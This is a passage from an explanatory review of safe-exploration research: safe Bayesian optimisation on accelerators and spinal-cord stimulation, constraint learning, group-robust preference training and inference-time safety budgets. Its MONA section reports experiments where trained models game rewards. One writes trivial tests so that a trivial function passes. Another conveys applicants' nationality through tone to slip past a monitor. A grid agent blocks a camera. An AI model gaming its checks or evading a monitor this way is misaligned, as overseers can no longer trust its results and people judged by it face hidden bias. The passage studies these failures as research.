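| Safe variant that adjusts one magnet at a time | Not reported | Beam interruption, stopped after 110 trials |
| LineBO without the safety check | Beam interruption at trial 19 | Not reported |
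| CMA-ES (an evolutionary search) | Violation at trial 12, no interruption | Beam interruption, stopped after 50 trials |
| Nelder–Mead (a classical search) | Violations at trials 2 to 4, interruption at trial 12 | Not reported |

The preferred method matched or beat both CMA-ES and the human operators in reducing losses. The most informative result, however, is that a safe variant caused an interruption in the full-intensity test. That test used an early configuration with no safety margin, which combined all 224 limits into a single constraint on the largest reading relative to its limit. This maximum has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another, but the model is designed for smooth curves. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either this mismatch or a noisy signal close to its limit caused the interruption, and they recommend a larger margin and a more cautious kernel. The preferred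 method used the same early configuration, so its two full-intensity runs without an interruption may be partly due to luck.

On the institute's X-ray laser, SwissFEL, the researchers combined readings from 16 loss monitors into one limit and saw no losses during tuning. Three algorithms, including CMA-ES, reached a similar final intensity. The version with limited steps caused fewer drops in intensity during tuning, which matters when scientists use the beam while operators tune it.

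### What Bosch reports

The accelerator tests show that a method can work on an industrial scale, but not that a company uses it routinely. In its undated account of this research, the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence lists tuning anti-lock brakes and adjusting manufacturing machines daily among the uses of reinforcement learning. It also acknowledges that requirements such as safety and data efficiency have "hampered its application to real systems to date". The center says that it applies its research to real systems and that its methods typically outperform hand-tuned controllers with much less effort. It gives no figures for their performance and names no product or factory that uses them.

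Bosch's *Probabilistic Modeling* describes a narrower use, which is keeping equipment safe on a test bench while an algorithm collects data, for instance on how a battery behaves. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, by the Bosch researchers Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, presents an algorithm that plans the inputs to a machine section by section, using the safety requirements and the measurements so far. They test it on a technical application, but this is a research test, and none of these accounts documents a specific deployment of safe exploration.

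### Patients with spinal cord injuries

Sui's clinical tests took place outside Krause's group. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, all at Caltech, presented the StageOpt algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). SafeOpt compares uncertainties to choose between trials that enlarge the safe set and trials that look for the best setting inside it. That comparison makes little sense if safety is a comfort rating and performance is grip strength. StageOpt enlarges the safe set first and then looks for the best setting, so clinicians can ask only about comfort in the first stage.

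The patient was paralysed in all four limbs and had a 32-channel electrode array to stimulate the spinal cord. In each trial the patient attempted to grip while the array delivered one pattern of stimulation. StageOpt chose the patterns from comparisons between them, and the researchers searched separately for the best frequency and strength within a narrow range. Bad patterns can be painful or set back rehabilitation. Over 10 weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm tried no unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, its patterns were clearly better than the physician's best choice.

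The test involved only one patient and did not compare the algorithm with any other. Sui and colleagues point out that the method also assumes the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. Ten weeks of practice could improve a patient's grip regardless of the stimulation pattern, which would make later patterns look better than earlier ones.

At Tsinghua, Sui's team worked on problems with many more settings. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduces HdSafeBO, which compresses each long list of settings into a short one and searches among the short lists. The compression should preserve distances, since the kernel depends on them. The algorithm searches a box around the best safe setting found so far, enlarging the box after a series of improvements and shrinking it after a series of failures. Any unsafe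 trial counts as a failure.

HdSafeBO also uses a weaker definition of safety than SafeOpt. The user picks a probability, and each trial must be safe with at least that probability. If the user picks 30%, the algorithm may try a setting whose predicted safety value is half a standard deviation below the limit, since it still has a 31% chance of being safe. For any probability above 50%, the method has to use a lower bound on the safety value, as SafeOpt does. Wei and colleagues argue that SafeOpt's caution makes it unworkable with so many settings. In their tests with 1,000 settings, SafeOpt could not enlarge its safe set.

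In those tests, which used artificial functions, 81% of HdSafeBO's samples were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for five other methods, including LineBO. HdSafeBO also found better settings. In a second simulation, a controller operated 55 muscles in an arm and hand that had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The researchers compressed the controller's 3,575 parameters to 325 and used the speed at which the bottle landed as the safety measure. The other methods made no progress with the full set of parameters. With the compressed set, those that made progress were slower than HdSafeBO and tried more unsafe settings.

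In the clinical test, one patient with paralysed legs had an implant with 16 contacts, so each setting had 17 numbers, one for each contact and one for the current. The researchers converted these into a 728-pixel map of the electric field and compressed the map to 16 numbers. They began with 132 settings based on clinical knowledge and ran 504 more trials in a month. The goal was to activate one muscle group without activating the others. This selectivity improved over the baseline for seven of eight target muscles. Three trials were unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no pain or injury.

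Three in 504 is 0.6%, far below the 19% of unsafe samples in the artificial tests. Clinical knowledge probably explains much of the difference, because it had already narrowed the range of settings. Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm's optimism could lead to more unsafe trials on an unexplored problem.

### How low the violation rate could be

A test without violations is compatible with a range of true violation rates. If each trial has the same chance p of a violation, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

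p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 trials this is 5.8%. A method that fails in one trial out of 20 on average would get through 50 trials without a failure about 8% of the time. The table shows the results of this calculation for four of the tests, including the earlier GoSafeOpt test on a robot arm. For tests with violations, it uses the corresponding formula.

| Test | Trials | Violations | Highest rate at 95% confidence |
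|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, first controller | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Robot arm, GoSafeOpt | 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Spinal stimulation, StageOpt | 564 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Spinal stimulation, HdSafeBO | 504 | 3 | 1.5% |

These figures are optimistic, because the trials were not independent. Each algorithm picks settings using its earlier results, and many trials stay well inside the region it has already classified as safe. In the StageOpt test, the physicians were confident that the safe region was complete after 300 to 400 trials, so the remaining trials hardly tested how well the algorithm classifies new patterns. Counting only the first 300 raises the limit from 0.5% to 1.0%.

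A record without violations is also stronger evidence of safety when another method failed under the same conditions. On the accelerator, ordinary algorithms interrupted the beam within 50 trials, so violations were a real risk. The clinical tests had no such comparison, and nobody knows how many unsafe patterns a careful physician would have tried.

The 564 trials in the StageOpt test all involved the same person, with one injury and one implant. They therefore count as a sample of one when estimating the share of patients who would experience at least one unsafe trial. By the formula, that share could be as high as 95%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 patients with no unsafe trials.

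## Learning from human feedback and the safety of language models

In the tests on machines and patients, somebody could state the safety limit in advance, such as a maximum rotation speed for the drone. Many tasks have no such numerical limit. A careful driver keeps a reasonable distance and slows down near a junction, but would struggle to write these habits down as mathematical constraints. During his doctorate at ETH, Lindner worked on learning such constraints from people's behaviour. After leaving the group, he and Bogunovic turned to language models.

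### Limits learned from demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that infers safety limits from examples of safe behaviour. The drivers in these examples have different goals, such as turning left or right, which the algorithm doesn't know. It assumes only that they all keep within the same limits. Earlier methods needed more information. For example, the method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) needed to know what each demonstrator was trying to minimise and how the system responds to every action.

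The algorithm, called CoCoRL, describes each driver by a list of averages, or features. Suppose that driver A spends an average of 4 seconds per trip close to another car and never speeds, while driver B never gets close to another car but speeds for 6 seconds. A car that tosses a coin before each trip and copies either A or B will average 2 seconds close to another car and 3 seconds of speeding. CoCoRL assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, so whatever the weights are, the car's average cost is halfway between A's and B's:

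cost of the mixture = ½ · cost of A + ½ · cost of B ≤ limit

The same holds for any other mixture, so the safe set contains every policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrators' features. With two drivers, this set is a line between two points, and with three it is a triangle. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set is safe if the demonstrations were, and that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. CoCoRL doesn't certify a car that never speeds and never gets close to another car, because that behavior is not on the line between A and B. This can look overcautious, but the two examples don't show that speeding is bad, and they are also consistent with the limit being a minimum speed.

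Like SafeOpt, CoCoRL starts from behaviour known to be safe and treats new behaviour as safe only if its assumptions rule out a violation. SafeOpt expands its safe set by running trials, so it needs a bound on how fast the score can change, whereas CoCoRL only fills in the space between demonstrations. CoCoRL then passes the inferred limits to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which may break them during training. The guarantee applies to the finished policy and, as in any constrained Markov decision process, holds on average over many trips.

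Demonstrations can also show that a policy is unsafe. If a driver who wants to go as fast as the limits allow averages 50 km/h, an otherwise identical policy that averages 55 km/h must break a limit, or the driver would have chosen it. Lindner and colleagues use this reasoning to divide policies into safe, unsafe and undecided, and suggest that an algorithm could request new demonstrations among the undecided ones. This would bring CoCoRL closer to SafeOpt, which uses similar reasoning and which Krause also co-authored. The CoCoRL paper does not cite SafeOpt or the safe-exploration papers by Berkenkamp and Turchetta.

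A more common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues show why this can be unsafe with a small example in which there are two actions and the limits allow each at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both actions, but then always choosing the first action is also optimal, and that breaks a limit.

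In simulated grids of 10 by 10 cells, with limits on how often the agent could enter certain cells, CoCoRL always returned safe policies. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning sometimes returned unsafe ones, including one given the demonstrators' true rewards. At a simulated road junction, the researchers learned limits from cars turning left or right and tested them on a car going straight on. They also learned limits at a junction with defensive drivers and tested them at one with aggressive drivers. CoCoRL was safe in both tests and needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, it sometimes found no policy inside its safe set and fell back on a controller that stops before the junction. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

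The demonstrations in these tests came from optimised software, not from people. With human drivers, it would be harder to justify assuming that every demonstration is safe. Someone also has to choose the features, and the method cannot learn a limit on a danger that no feature measures. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) adds that a safe set built from averages in this way is unsuitable for the environments it tests, and proposes a method that tolerates a few unsafe demonstrations.

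### MONA and rewards that depend on later steps

At Google DeepMind, Lindner was a main author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a method against reward hacking. It addresses hacks that take more than one step, where an early action sets up a later reward that the agent doesn't deserve. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, but this fails if the agent's strategy is too complicated for people to recognise as bad.

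MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what an action earns during training:

ordinary training: reward now + expected total of all later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what happens next. A long plan can still earn reward, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

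One of the programming problems in the experiments asks for a function that returns "True" if a triangle has at least two equal sides. The agent first writes ten tests and then writes the function. The tests earn up to 0.1 for being valid and correct, and the function earns up to 1 for the share of the tests that it passes. Nobody checks whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent can therefore test only triangles with two equal sides, and a function that always returns "True" will pass. If an honest attempt at the function would pass 70% of a varied set of tests (an invented figure), the rewards are:

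| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the function | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only triangles with two equal sides | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Varied triangles | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because of the reward that follows, whereas MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. An overseer who recognised the value of varied tests could also give them a higher forecast, but in the experiment the forecast was the reward for valid and correct tests.

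Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, ten times with each method. Ordinary training produced high rewards and trivial tests, but its functions did badly on a separate set of 10 to 20 reliable tests per problem. Training with MONA produced lower rewards but better functions. Because the model could already solve such problems, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. The experiment therefore shows that the hack can arise, but not how often it would under normal instructions.

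In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With both methods the penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the model trained in the ordinary way still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had hardly any money to spare. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the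 nationality made little difference to its score.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. For example, an agent that pushes in one box in 10 steps earns 0.90, while one that takes 30 steps to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole earns 1.70. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but one trained with MONA did not.

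The source of the forecast mattered. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result that a fixed copy of the model achieved from the rewritten text. The hack came back because the agent learned to write hints that the copy would pick up.

MONA has several limits, most of which Farquhar and colleagues name themselves:

- It does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the agent could write a function that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be.
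- It can make an agent less capable. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a mistake and later called brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In theory, MONA matches the best policy if the forecasts are perfect. If the forecasts are an expert's own expected results, it does at least as well as the expert.
- It removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent could stumble on the first step of a hack by accident. The researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a model trained on short-term rewards might still learn to pursue long-term goals.
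- Looking further ahead does not always earn more, which makes the trade-off hard to state as a theorem. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The experiments also provide limited evidence. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three tasks to contain a hack. They report inconclusive results from another task, in which two agents bid in auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents never learned to do so consistently, so the task couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient.

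MONA doesn't cite the Zurich group's work, but it discusses the general idea of keeping an agent within a safe range of actions and gives managing a data centre's workload as a suitable use. The objection is that a safe range is hard to define for a general-purpose agent, which usually has many ways to achieve the same result. A drone controller with two gains doesn't have this problem.

### Training for the worst-served group

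Language models usually learn from comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. If most of these people belong to one group, training on the average comparison favours that group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains for the group the model serves worst. Bogunovic, then at University College London, is the last author, and two of the other authors were at ETH.

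Their method builds on Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts a language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

where the margin m measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the original model did. The loss is small if m is large and positive, and it grows if the model favours the wrong answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comparisons. The group-robust objective is

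minimise, over models, the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose that group A supplies 90% of the comparisons and group B supplies 10%, and that training has to choose between two models. In this invented example, every comparison within a group has the same margin:

| | Margin, A | Margin, B | Loss, A | Loss, B | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
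| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, which favours the answers that group B rejects, while the group-robust objective selects model 2, which leans towards each group's preferred answer.

Ramesh and colleagues give each group a weight that grows exponentially with the group's loss, and use these weights to update the model. If the two groups start with equal weights and the step size is 1, one update with model 1's losses changes the weights to about 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so a small group doesn't lose influence just because its comparisons come up less often. When the researchers fine-tuned language models on opinion data from different parts of the world, their method significantly improved results for the worst-served groups and made the losses more equal, compared with methods that ignore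 groups.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two objectives. The weights create another difficulty. If a group's comparisons are inconsistent, its loss stays high whatever the model does, so the model may train mostly on noise.

Bogunovic's earlier robustness research with Krause also focused on preparing for the worst case. But Ramesh and colleagues present their method as an extension of robust optimisation over groups, which other researchers had already applied to language models and computer vision. The method has no safe set and no limit on individual answers, so it resembles the robustness work more than safe exploration.

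### A safety budget for generated text

Bogunovic's other paper on language models is much closer to safe reinforcement learning. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate model assigns each token a safety cost, and the total must not exceed a budget.

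An ordinary constrained process limits only the average cost, but Ji and colleagues want every answer to stay within the budget, so they add the remaining budget to the state. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

remaining budget = previous budget − cost of the new token

If three tokens use 3, 4 and 5 units of a budget of 10, the budget falls to 7, then 3, then −2. No token can add to the budget, so an answer that has used up its budget cannot recover, and the algorithm can abandon it early.

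The algorithm, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches among its possible answers:

1. Sample several short continuations of the text.
2. Estimate whether each can be completed within the budget. A small neural network called the critic predicts this from the language model's internal state, along with the quality of the finished answer.
3. Give a large penalty to any continuation that the critic does not expect to stay within the budget, and score the others by predicted quality.
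4. Keep the best few and continue from them until the answers are complete. Then check the actual costs.
5. If no continuation is safe, sample again without the tokens that the failed attempts used in the same positions.

The theorem behind this uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, so a policy with any chance of exceeding it has an infinite expected penalty. A policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within the budget with probability 1, or "almost surely". The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the algorithm finds the best one.

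In practice, InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, a limited number of samples and a critic that can make mistakes. With a penalty of 100, a 1% chance of an unsafe answer adds only 1 to the expected cost, which a large enough gain in answer quality could outweigh. Fiedler and colleagues found a similar gap between SafeOpt's theorem and the way people run the algorithm.

The researchers tested InferenceGuard on two language models with seven billion parameters: Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 37,400 training and 3,400 test examples. To train the critic, they generated five answers to each training prompt. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca's answers and all of Beaver's within a safety cost budget of 10, the highest rates among the methods compared. The rest of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget, although the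 theorem guarantees that none will. With Beaver, InferenceGuard also produced the most helpful answers, as measured by a reward model. Methods that subtracted a fixed multiple of the safety cost from the reward did not keep every answer within the budget, and they were often too cautious with answers that were already safe.

The researchers came to word their claim more carefully. In the February 2025 abstract, they wrote that their approach "ensures" safe answers almost surely, but in a later version they wrote that it "aims" to generate them. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) also added "On" to the title of the journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*. The journal version came out after Bogunovic moved to Basel, but the 2025 version lists him at University College London.

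This paper cites the Zurich group's work as background, naming a 2016 paper by Turchetta and colleagues on safe exploration and a 2017 paper by Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause on learning safe policies. However, Ji and colleagues took the idea of adding the remaining budget to the state from a 2022 paper by Sootla and colleagues and extended it to language models. The citations do not show that the method grew out of the Zurich group's work.

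Even a perfect implementation would guarantee only that the measured cost stays within the budget. The cost model, trained on human judgements, can miss harmful text. The safety rates in the results are calculated with the same model, so they cannot show its mistakes. Suppose a language model produces 60 harmless and 40 harmful answers, and the cost model passes all the harmless ones and 2 of the harmful ones. If the algorithm keeps only answers that pass, the reported safety rate will be 100%, although 2 of the 62 answers, or about 3%, are harmful. People who try to provoke harmful answers might find such mistakes more often, and Ji and colleagues leave that case to future work.
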